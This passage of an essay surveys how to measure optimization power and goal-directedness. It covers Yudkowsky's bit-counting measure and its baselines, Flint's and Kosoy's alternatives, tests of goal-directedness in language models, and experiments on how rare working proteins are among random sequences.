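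A probability distribution avoids both results, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and so have to shrink as the numbers grow. The score then depends on how fast they shrink. If each number is half as likely as the one before, reaching a million scores a million bits. If the chance of reaching at least n is instead 1/(n + 1), reaching a million scores only about 20 bits, even though both distributions give 0 a probability of one half.

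### Candidate baselines

If every outcome counts equally, the measure depends only on what fraction of the listed outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. This works well for dice and combination locks, where the list has natural units and we have no reason to favour one item over another. In other cases, the number depends mostly on how someone wrote the list.

The natural alternative baseline is what would happen without the agent. The bits then measure the difference the agent made, and outcomes that break physical laws no longer affect the number because they wouldn't have happened anyway. The difficulty is deciding what to remove. If the friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport were absent, Yudkowsky would presumably call a taxi. If the taxi would get him there 95% of the time, the friend's driving scores 0.07 bits. If the friend instead stays in the car but turns at random,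 and this works one time in a thousand, the same drive scores 10 bits. The second baseline removes only the friend's steering, which is closer to what Yudkowsky meant, but it requires imagining an unrealistic driver.

The score also depends on whether the baseline includes changes that would happen over time without an optimizer. *Optimisation Measures* allows the default distribution to describe either the state of affairs before anyone optimizes or a world in which nobody does. Suppose a path is free of snow on one winter morning in 16, but on a sunny day the snow melts by noon with probability 7/8. On a sunny day, someone who clears the path by noon scores 4 bits against the morning's odds but only 0.19 bits against the odds that the snow would have melted by then anyway.

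A baseline without the agent also changes with the surroundings, as it should. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A taco in the desert has a lower baseline probability, so getting one scores higher. The commenter objected that working out how unlikely the taco is seemed to be most of the problem the measure was meant to solve.

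*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also permits a default action as the baseline. The score then measures how much better the agent did than it would have done by following a fixed routine. A default action is easier to specify than a world without the agent, but "do nothing" is not always a neutral choice. For a driver on a motorway, it might mean letting go of the wheel. If an unsteered car stays on the road for a minute one time in a thousand, a minute of ordinary driving scores about 10 bits against that baseline, but nearly zero if the default is ordinary driving.

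A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed a Solomonoff prior, which gives higher probability to outcomes that shorter computer programs can produce. Each extra bit of program length roughly halves the probability. This prior works for unlimited search spaces, and the score then measures how rarely randomly chosen programs would do as well. It also makes orderly outcomes more probable, which lowers their scores. A thousand switches all set to "up" score 1,000 bits with equal counting, but at most 50 bits with the Solomonoff prior if a 50-bit program can print "up" a thousand times. This baseline also involves a choice, because the exact figure depends on the programming language.

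In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Altair applies the same weighting to explanations of an outcome. Someone who sees a coin land heads 20 times in a row should suspect that it always lands heads, because that explanation is simple and makes the result far more likely than a fair coin would. A state with a short description is thus a sign that something other than chance produced it. When the weighting is instead used as a baseline for outcomes, it makes the orderly state less surprising and lowers its score.

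People also measure intelligence, without noticing, from a baseline of what a person could do without effort. Yudkowsky observed that a solution that seems obvious to humans doesn't impress them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress, since programs that did worse than the "obvious" solutions seemed to have less than no intelligence.

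Altair writes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that the choice depends on what one wants to measure against. His example is a rocket carrying samples home from another planet. Someone who knows nothing about the rocket might treat every position between the two planets as equally likely. Someone who knows how much fuel it carries might consider only outcomes that release that much energy, and someone who knows the launch site might consider only orbits that pass through it. The samples' safe return becomes less surprising with each added fact.

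### Would an all-knowing observer find any optimization?

Garrett Baker thought this dependence on knowledge was a serious flaw. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he objected that learning more about an agent's inner workings would make its results less surprising, so the measure would count them as less optimized. A programmer who knew where their own optimization algorithm would end up would have to conclude that it was not optimizing at all.

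Altair replied that the measure is how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed there was no optimizer. Someone who knows about the optimizer expects it to succeed, but the calculation doesn't use that expectation.

Baker answered that nothing would ever be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory from that. Altair said that Yudkowsky had provided a measure of optimization, not a definition, just as length measures an object without defining "object". Another commenter thought the comparison was poor because length is a fact about the object, while a probability describes somebody's beliefs.

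Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder puts the chance that the room would otherwise end up tidy at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits when it succeeds. If the builder becomes more confident that the room would stay untidy and lowers that chance to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits, so in this case more knowledge makes the robot look like a *stronger* optimizer.

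In a deterministic world, an all-knowing observer would be certain how the room would look without the robot. The robot's score would be infinite if the room would have been untidy, because a tidy room had no chance at all, and zero if it would have been tidy anyway. Baker was therefore wrong that optimization would disappear, but he was right that the number depends on the observer. To get a score between zero and infinity in such a world, an observer must either be ignorant of something or choose to consider a range of circumstances.

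The reply about the robot also proposed a controlled experiment, which would avoid the need to imagine other worlds. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets up the room the same way and records what happens without it. This is an improvement because the baseline becomes a frequency that other people can check. But if the experimenter could recreate the room exactly, every run without the robot would end the same way, and the score would again be zero or infinite. To arrive at 11 bits, the experimenter would need thousands of varied runs, and someone would have to decide what may vary, such as the mess, the weather, or whether a helpful flatmate comes home.

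Altair hoped that description length, which Daniel C also uses, would be more objective. Altair suggested that a system is objectively undergoing optimization if its shortest description is getting shorter, as happens when water freezes, but he was still working on the mathematics. Description length doesn't depend on preferences, so water freezing in a pipe would count as optimization whether or not the householder wanted it to freeze.

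### Flint's definition without a baseline

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) removes the probability baseline in another way. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, called the basin of attraction, and that keeps heading for the same target set when something disturbs it along the way.

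Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the new value, and the program still finishes at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team of builders, like the square-root program, recovers from interference. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

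Billiard balls eventually come to rest, but moving one a few inches while they are in motion changes where they stop. A satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one. Neither is an optimizing system, because neither returns to a target after a disturbance. A ball in a valley is one, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree.

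Flint's definition deals well with a problem posed by Daniel Filan, who pointed out that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimizer because it confines water molecules to a small set of positions. Yudkowsky's measure can give the cap an absurdly high score. Suppose that without the cap, each molecule in a litre of water would be equally likely to end up inside or outside the bottle, independently of the others. If someone ranks "all inside" highest, the cap scores about 3 × 10²⁵ bits, one for each molecule, just as ten switches score 10. Under Flint's definition, the cap is not an optimizer because the water starts inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return.

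Filan had also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could earn nothing without it. A baseline that removes one part at a time has this problem, because the liver, the heart and the brain would each get credit for the whole income. Flint replied that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The definition applies to the whole system. In some systems one part is recognizably the engine, such as a robot that moves a vase, but a growing tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

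Robustness also covers what the bit counts leave out in the coin and password cases. The AI with the Dyson sphere could keep the coin from landing heads despite a huge range of attempts to stop it, which 1 bit does not reflect. The man with the password would be helpless if the bank changed it, and his bit count does not reflect that either.

Flint's definition does not produce a single number and, like Yudkowsky's 2006 definition, cannot rank one success above another. Flint proposes assessing robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, but these don't combine into a total. The robot in the valley can overcome barriers that would stop a rolling ball, yet changing one bit of its memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on which disturbances one counts.

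In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair considered how to measure robustness. He proposed an experiment in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One would take a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing small moving shapes, flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 generations and count how many shapes survive. He expected most flips to be either harmless or fatal. But he found no single intuitive measure of robustness, partly because different kinds of disturbance have different units. For example, there is no obvious way to compare a change in a particle's position with a change in its momentum.

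The definition also needs a way to judge whether the target set is small. Flint considers whether the whole universe is an optimizing system, since it drifts towards maximum disorder from almost any starting point. Flint concludes that it is not, or only extremely weakly, because a configuration picked at random would almost certainly be close to maximum disorder already, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. The argument is sound, but it relies on picking a configuration at random, which requires a baseline.

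## Whose preferences the measure uses, and how they are inferred

The formula for optimization power takes the process's own preference ordering as given. Without some restriction on orderings, the formula would be worthless, because every outcome comes first in some ordering. For example, thirty tosses of a fair coin produce one of about a billion equally likely sequences. After the tosses, someone could credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization power by choosing an ordering that ranks the resulting sequence first, or with zero bits by choosing one that ranks it last.

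The same ambiguity affects deliberate acts. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch saves the world and gives off a photon of waste heat. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that another mind might see a creature that wanted to emit a photon and hit the switch by accident.

### Paying for the goal

Yudkowsky had raised the coin problem himself. His answer draws on minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to send together with the data. An observer may attribute a goal to a process only if stating the goal, and how good the process is at reaching it, shortens the whole message.

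He gave no figures, but we can derive them from the formula. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on the baseline. The sender needs −log₂ p bits to report an outcome of baseline probability p without mentioning a goal. The sender can instead state the goal as an ordering of outcomes, add that the outcome lies in the top 2⁻ᵏ, and report which of those top outcomes occurred. That last step takes k fewer bits than the report without a goal. If the sender puts the cut-off at the outcome reached, k is the optimization power. Stating the goal therefore shortens the message when the optimization power exceeds the number of bits needed to state the goal and the power.

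Suppose a cat has 16 places to sleep, and a sender tells a receiver each day which one it chose. The temperatures of the places change from day to day, and both parties know them. Reporting the cat's choice takes 4 bits a day. If the receiver knows that the cat always picks one of the two warmest places, the report takes only 1 bit a day. Telling the receiver this takes 10 bits: 6 to pick "warmth" from a list of 64 goals, and 4 to pick a level of power from a list of 16.

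| Observations | Plain message | Goal and power | Remaining detail | Total with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 3 days | 12 bits | 10 bits | 3 bits | 13 bits |
| Cat, 10 days | 40 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| 30 random-looking tosses | 30 bits | 30 bits or more | 0 bits | 30 bits or more |

Positing the goal shortens the overall description of the observations from the fourth day onward. It never does so for the coin, because most sequences have no description shorter than themselves. Yudkowsky described the process as using some evidence to establish that there is an optimizer and some to work out its target and power. The result must then explain more than the evidence used to reach it, leaving an "epistemic profit".

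The number of bits needed to name a goal depends on the list of possible goals. If the list had a separate goal for every possible ten-day sequence of sleeping places, naming one would take 40 bits, and the cat's behaviour could never offset them. Hanson pointed out that without a narrow enough prior over preferences, one can explain any behaviour as optimization, though he found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimizers keep their preferences for longer than the interval between our observations, and that things of the same kind often want similar things.

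*Recognizing Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the same assumption to a harder case, in which an explorer on an alien planet finds a machine with superconducting cables and dozens of perfectly meshing gears. The explorer concludes that somebody designed it, despite having no idea what it is for. According to Yudkowsky, the explorer expects orderly goals, ones that do not change at random from moment to moment, and durable parts and a way to transmit force are useful for many such goals. Nobody could detect an alien whose goals were as disordered as static on a television screen. One reader objected that calling the gears well made because they hold together already assumes a purpose, since a bomb is supposed to fly apart. The reader was right that the explorer assumes something, but assuming orderly goals is much weaker than assuming a particular purpose.

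### When a mechanical account does as well

Yudkowsky required that describing something in terms of goals shorten the message, and also that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. The second condition rules out cases like a coin that lands heads 30 times in a row. Describing it as a coin that wants heads and always gets its way takes far fewer than 30 bits, but it is simpler to say that the coin always lands heads. He thought descriptions in terms of goals do better when disturbances make the intermediate steps too hard to predict but leave the final result predictable. The cat meets the second condition unless some simple rule, such as "always the kitchen chair", also fits its behaviour.

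Yudkowsky accepted that the answer depends on who is asking. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as we predict machinery, without needing to mention their goals.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Their "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and their "agent" is something that approximately optimizes a stated function. They started with even odds between the two and updated those odds by Bayes' rule as the system acted.

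In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal, so naming one takes 2 bits. A device picks its next move based on what is in front of it and the move it made last. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so a full table of rules takes 48 bits, although the calculation counts only the situations the triangle has met. The calculation found an agent more probable for some of the triangle's paths and a device more probable for others.

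They also discussed thermostats and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The two descriptions of a thermostat are about equally simple, which makes Kennaway's example a borderline case. The network that picked AlphaGo's moves is clearly better described as an agent, because a mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers, while the goal is just to win at Go.

### Tail probabilities and likelihood ratios

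The reader who compared the number of bits to a p-value denied Yudkowsky's claim that the number "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". The number comes from a tail probability, but updating requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result with an optimizer divided by its probability without one. A 10-bit result is therefore evidence against the presence of an optimizer that always achieves at least 100 bits.

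The reader allowed that Yudkowsky's claim might hold if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. In that case it does hold, up to a constant factor. For example, suppose the baseline is continuous and an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 200 bits. A 10-bit result then favours an optimizer by about 7 to 1, not 1,024 to 1, and a result below about 7 bits is evidence against one. Each additional bit doubles the odds.

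The objection does not apply to the message-length criterion. An efficient code gives each message a length of −log₂ of its probability, so the cat's saving of 20 bits, after subtracting the bits needed to name the goal, corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favor of the goal. A sender who claimed an optimizer of at least 100 bits could not report a 10-bit result. Yudkowsky put the two ideas under one heading, but only the message length does what he wanted.

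### A bottle cap, a liver and a planet

A water bottle's cap can get a very high score for keeping the water molecules inside. It fails Yudkowsky's second condition, because describing it as a rigid object of a certain shape explains everything it does. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, conceded that the cap fails this condition in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018). The condition still made him uneasy, because he thought a system that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code, should surely count as an optimizer.

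He added the case of his liver and his bank balance because a liver is hard to describe mechanically, which satisfies the second condition. But the liver fails the first condition, because someone who knows that it "maximizes income" can predict almost nothing about its chemistry. Commenters suggested that health was a much better candidate for its goal.

Yudkowsky's criterion has a more serious problem for Filan's purpose, which was to inspect a program, such as a trained neural network, and find out whether it contained an optimizer before anyone ran it. If the sender and receiver both have the code, the sender doesn't need to send it, and the receiver can use it to predict the program's behaviour exactly. By that criterion, they would then have no reason to call anything in the program an optimizer. Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, and in a later review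 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

The bottle cap scores well on tests that measure how much worse things would be without it. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan described the reverse problem, optimizers that fail such tests. Suppose a woman waters her garden every evening, and a neighbour would do it if she ever forgot. The plants would be just as healthy without her, so she scores zero, even though her goal predicts when she will fetch the hose.

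The hardest case is the principle of least action, a law of physics. Under this law, a planet moving between two points in a given time takes the path with the lowest "action", a quantity calculated from its energy along the way (strictly, the action need only be stationary). A commenter asked whether this made the principle infinitely intelligent, since it always finds a better path than he can. The formula does give an infinite score if a continuous baseline puts no probability on the one best path.

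Message length alone does not show whether something is an optimizer. Orseau and colleagues observed that "wanting to reach the ground" fails to explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "minimizing action" explains it perfectly. The second explanation is also about as short as Newton's laws and makes the same predictions. A planet also follows this principle, but it is not an optimizer by Yudkowsky's standard, because it has no narrow final result that is easier to predict than the steps. The principle takes the end point as given, and a planet knocked off course ends up somewhere else, which an observer can't predict without working out the motion.

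### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a score for policies that accounts for the complexity of the goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Every policy is the best one for some goal, because the goal can be to follow that policy, so this is not enough to make a policy goal-directed.

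Kosoy instead considers all policies that would do at least as well by the proposed goal, and finds the simplest. The score is

g = C(simplest policy that does as well) − C(goal) − cost of the beliefs

where C is complexity in bits. The beliefs are the agent's expectations about its surroundings, and they cost more the further they depart, in KL divergence, from a standard starting point. The policy's score is the highest g that any combination of goal and beliefs gives it.

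Suppose the simplest program that plays chess as well as a given machine takes 50,000 bits, while stating the goal of winning takes 2,000 bits and stating the beliefs takes 1,000. The machine scores at least 47,000 bits. The made-up goal "play exactly these moves" takes about 50,000 bits to state, so it gives a score of about zero. A sequence of 30 coin tosses also scores about zero, for the same reason.

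C can't simply be program length. "Find the best policy for this goal" is itself a short program, so no computable policy would need many more bits than its goal and beliefs. Orseau and colleagues had the same problem with their devices and considered a prior that penalizes computing time. Kosoy's C likewise includes time and memory. She later found a version that uses program length alone, but it relies on a prior that no computer can calculate.

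With the goal and beliefs fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies, using a baseline that makes simpler policies more probable. Subtracting the other two terms serves the same purpose as his message-length criterion. It is less clear whether the score identifies one goal. Kosoy conjectured that any two goals giving a policy a high enough score would recommend nearly equivalent behaviour, but later thought her formal statement of this was false. She also left open how hard the score is to compute.

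### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that is easier to calculate, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by assuming that it is acting at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

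- For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill.
- Choose the level that best predicts what the mouse does, in this case 80%.
- Take the average log probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the average for random guessing.

With natural logarithms the result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, whereas Yudkowsky's measure would give it an average of half a bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour isn't random either. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score.

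The score is an average log likelihood ratio, so the p-value objection doesn't apply. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

If the goal is unknown, the calculation uses whichever goal in a chosen class best predicts behavior, with no penalty for complexity, so made-up goals are still a danger. MacDermott and colleagues avoid them by considering only goals about certain variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and excluding goals about its own actions. If goals about actions were allowed, any system that behaves deterministically would get the maximum score. For this reason, they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces.

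They tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff and a target. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching the target was now weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the best-fitting goal was to reach only those squares, a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had set.

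### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that such measures don't separate trying from ability. They gave models the goal in the prompt and tested each part of the task separately to estimate what a model could achieve if it used its abilities fully. For example, if a model builds an 18 cm tower when random building would give 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 19 cm, it scores 0.75. Most of the eight models they tested, all since superseded, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks.

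Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a square on a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed the model's only goal was the one in its prompt would have mispredicted those moves.

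They also trained a second network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from mistaken beliefs about the grid. A measure based on the real grid would count those failures as weak pursuit of the goal. The evidence is only correlational, because altering the activity in single layers did not change the model's moves.

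*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also looks inside models as they write code, for signs of sub-goals. It contrasts Dennett's view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are real internal states that cause behaviour. If Fodor is right, a shorter message is evidence that a system has a goal, but the goal itself is an internal state.

Rajcic and Søgaard (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025) doubt that any of these methods can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or an end to hunger, and its behaviour is consistent with all three. Choosing by message length selects the goal with the shortest description, but which goal that is depends on the observer's language. An experimenter can learn more by swapping the cheese for bread, though other swaps will always remain untested.

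## Why a small target need not be hard to find

Given an outcome space, a baseline and a ranking, the number of bits measures how rare a result is. For blind guessing, it also measures how hard the result was to reach, since a target worth k bits takes about 2ᵏ random tries. Other search methods can take far fewer tries or far more, and Yudkowsky's readers raised this point as soon as he proposed the measure.

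### Slopes and traps

Shane Legg objected in a comment on *Optimization* that a searcher will easily find a tiny target, even in an enormous space, if a smooth slope leads to it. If there is no such slope, or if the slope leads away from the best point, the search may be nearly hopeless even when the target is larger and the space smaller.

Suppose a lamp lights only when every switch in a row is in its correct position, and the searcher doesn't know the correct positions. In one version, a meter also shows how many switches are correct.

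| Switches | Feedback | Bits for success | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lamp and meter | 100 | About 100 |
| 100 | Lamp only | 100 | About 6 × 10²⁹ on average |
| 20 | Lamp only | 20 | About 524,000 on average |

With the meter, the searcher flips each switch once and flips it back if the reading falls. The target among 100 switches is about 10²⁴ times rarer than the target among 20, but finding it with a meter takes about 5,000 times fewer tries than finding the target among 20 without one.

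A meter can also lead a searcher away from the best setting. Suppose the meter reads higher the more of 20 switches are up, but reads highest when all 20 are down. A searcher who follows it will end with all 20 up from nearly any starting position, without finding the better setting. The failure barely shows in Yudkowsky's measure, which gives the best of about a million settings 20 bits and the second-best 19.

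Phil Goetz, another reader, gave the mathematical example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with any number of dimensions and any range. Enlarging the space raises the score without limit but makes the problem no harder.

One reader suggested that a change of coordinates could turn a hard space into an easy one, making their target sizes comparable. Legg agreed that this was possible. One could list all the points in order of desirability and take the first. But drawing up that list would require solving the problem, so finding the target would no longer test anything.

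Tim Tyler wrote that if nobody counts the time, trials or resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Trying every setting of the 100 switches is certain to succeed, so it scores the full 100 bits, the same as the searcher with the meter, but at a billion settings a second it could take 40 trillion years. Tyler thought the conventional measures were more useful: the cost of a solution, the time it takes, the number of trials, and how many of those trials have to be done one after another. These measures also don't require knowledge of the parts of the space that the search never visited. He thought Yudkowsky's number mostly reflected the size of the problem space, and asked why Yudkowsky called it a "power" rather than a "factor".

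Counting bits per second would penalize exhaustive search. Richard Kennaway considered this measure when MinibearRex (2012) reposted *Measuring Optimization Power*, but noted that the rate would be proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

A commenter called David proposed a different fix under *Measuring Optimization Power*. He compared a program that can only walk uphill with one that can find the highest peak in a mountain range. On a single smooth hill, both reach the summit and get the same score. David wanted to score them on their average over a whole class of landscapes, where the first program would keep getting stuck on foothills. This separates the two programs, but someone also has to decide which landscapes belong to the class.

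### Ten million identical bits

A commenter named Toby gave the sharpest example, comparing two tasks. In one, a program has to output ten million bits such that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the ten million bits have to form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the first task is far easier, because a few lines of code solve it.

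Toby guessed that the songs outnumber the constant strings by a factor of millions, which would lower the score by only 20 bits or so. The true factor must be far larger. At a common quality setting, ten million bits hold about 78 seconds of music, and if a composer had just two acceptable choices in each second, that alone would give 2⁷⁸ songs. Even then, out of ten million bits, the song would score only 77 fewer than the constant string, which is trivial to produce.

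Toby also described a route-planning problem with only two correct answers. If its answers were ten million bits long, solving it would score exactly the same as printing ten million zeros, however hard the problem was.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because Toby can see a short program that solves it. Inventing that program took work, which Toby's mind did without apparent effort. A mind too dim to see the pattern might struggle over every bit, and might also find it very easy to sing MP3s. For someone who submits random strings to a black box that answers only yes or no, the constant string really is the harder of the two. (He called it the "alternating-bits" problem, which is a different task with the same score.)

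Someone answered that the constant string would again be much easier to find if the box graded each string on a scale from bad to good instead of giving only a yes or no. This is right. Suppose the box reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits match. Flipping every bit from some position to the end of the string changes exactly one pair, so a searcher can fix the pairs one at a time and finish in about ten million tries, whereas with the yes-or-no box the number of tries has about three million digits.

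In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky granted that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he preferred to ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. He doubted that a space has an ease independent of the search method. On a smooth slope, natural selection would move in small steps, while a human would calculate how the slope was changing and jump ahead. He asked which of these was the slope's "inherent easiness". He took random selection as his base case because he saw no other absolute standard.

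This also explains why he distinguished a program's work from its programmers' work. He thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue itself, and the programmers, perhaps together with the economy that built their hardware, with natural selection. A person's brainstem regulates breathing all day without any effort from the person. A superhuman programmer might find writing a chess program as easy as adding up a column of figures, and the program would play just as well.

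Legg said he had encountered these issues in his own work on defining machine intelligence, and that they did not answer his objection. Yudkowsky had introduced the number of bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind". A high number should therefore indicate a powerful mind, but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can score arbitrarily high.

Yudkowsky had a good answer to the case of the constant string. He wrote that on a single problem, stating the goal instead of the output may not shorten the message much. A program that prints ten million zeros is fully described by its output, so his criterion doesn't require calling it an optimizer. That answer doesn't cover Goetz's example, a program that walks to zero from any starting point in any number of dimensions. This program reaches the same goal under many conditions, which is what Yudkowsky asked of an optimizer. He accepted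 that it would count as one, since he considered difficulty, optimization power and intelligence to be separate things and was measuring optimization power.

That reply saves the definition, but it means the number of bits alone cannot support any claim about how hard a target is to hit. Such a claim must also specify the search method, whether the searcher is an engineer, a species or a neural network's training procedure.

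### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky tried to account for the resources an optimizer uses by dividing its optimization power by them, and he took the result as a measure of intelligence. One reader had objected that if intelligence meant the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that a man who could still shape the world as he wished without limbs must be very intelligent.

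Yudkowsky also needed a correction like this to keep natural selection from looking as intelligent as people. Natural selection had produced butterflies, which no engineer could build, but it had taken 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He was confident that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

Dividing bits by the number of guesses is a poor measure of intelligence even for a searcher that guesses at random. The best of a million random guesses is typically worth about 20 bits, and the best of a trillion about 40. That is 20 bits per million guesses in the first case and 0.00004 in the second, so this measure would rate the same guesser half a million times less intelligent after the longer search.

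The same arithmetic shows why Yudkowsky's two minds need not be equally well designed. One achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. A guesser would need about a trillion times as many guesses to go from 40 bits to 80, so a mind that does it with twice the operations must have a much better method. Yudkowsky likewise said that the second mind was probably the more optimized of the two.

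Hanson's alternative, which economists call a production function, shows how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same. Every doubling of guesses adds one bit for the random guesser, while the searcher with the meter needs no more than 100 tries and gains nothing from further ones. The whole curve distinguishes the two searchers, which a single ratio cannot do reliably.

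Yudkowsky wondered whether dividing a small gain in output by a small increase in input was much less naive than dividing the totals. His stronger doubts concerned the inputs. Division works for inputs with interchangeable units, such as processor cycles. But if a writer draws on a thousand unique memories to produce one unique essay, nobody can say how much resource went into it. Economists compare unlike goods by their market prices, but somebody has to set those prices, and he thought they wouldn't help in judging how smart the economy itself was. An observer can't learn the right exchange rate by watching, either. If a mind would rather have two units of processing than one of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be poor at using its processor.

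Yudkowsky ended by admitting that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and he invited economists to do better. His later work moved toward Hanson's kind of question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* names the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

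### How rare is a working protein?

Nobody can measure what fraction of atomic arrangements make a car, but biochemists have measured an analogous fraction for proteins. Szostak took part in one such experiment before he proposed functional information, the biologists' version of the formula, in 2003. He developed the idea with Robert Hazen and others in 2007.

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, looked for proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. They began with about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids in random order, joined to the messenger RNA that encoded it. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, notes that this link makes sequencing simpler, because capturing a protein also captures its RNA. Keefe and Szostak then progressively increased the share of proteins in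 the library that bound ATP.

Keefe and Szostak found four new kinds of ATP-binding protein, with no apparent relation to each other or to any biological protein in the databases. Four in 6 × 10¹² is one in 1.5 trillion, or 40 bits. They estimate that the true frequency is higher, about one in 10¹¹, or 37 bits, presumably because the procedure loses some working proteins. The frequency seemed similar to what others had found in libraries of random RNA.

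There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80 amino acids, so the library contained roughly one in 10⁹¹ of them. Sampling such a small fraction doesn't spoil the estimate, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on how many hits it contains and hardly at all on the size of the whole space. An opinion poll of a thousand people likewise works about as well in a large country as in a small one. The estimate is still rough, because there were only four hits. The experiment also avoids much of the argument over baselines, because its baseline was a physical mixture in a tube.

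One particular chain of 80 amino acids is a 346-bit target. Binding ATP with any chain of that length is only a 37-bit target, because about 10⁹³ different chains can do it. Anyone who calculates the odds against a protein therefore has to decide whether the target is that exact protein or any protein that does the same job. In this case, the choice changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁹³.

The number also depends on how good the protein has to be. *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability* (Chaput and Szostak, 2004) describes further work on one of the four. Earlier work had made it bind ATP tightly, but it dissolved too poorly for them to study its physical properties. Chaput and Szostak made a pool of variants and selected among them over several rounds, under conditions that made it increasingly hard for a protein to stay folded.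 A protein that binds ATP and also folds stably is rarer than one that merely binds, so finding one counts as more bits of optimization. They got one by improving a protein that already half worked, so they didn't need a correspondingly larger random library.

Blind sampling could not have found a much smaller target. A library of 6 × 10¹² random proteins will usually contain at least one that hits a 40-bit target, but it has only about one chance in 200 of containing one that hits a 50-bit target, and practically no chance for a 100-bit target.

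### Natural selection and the box of atoms

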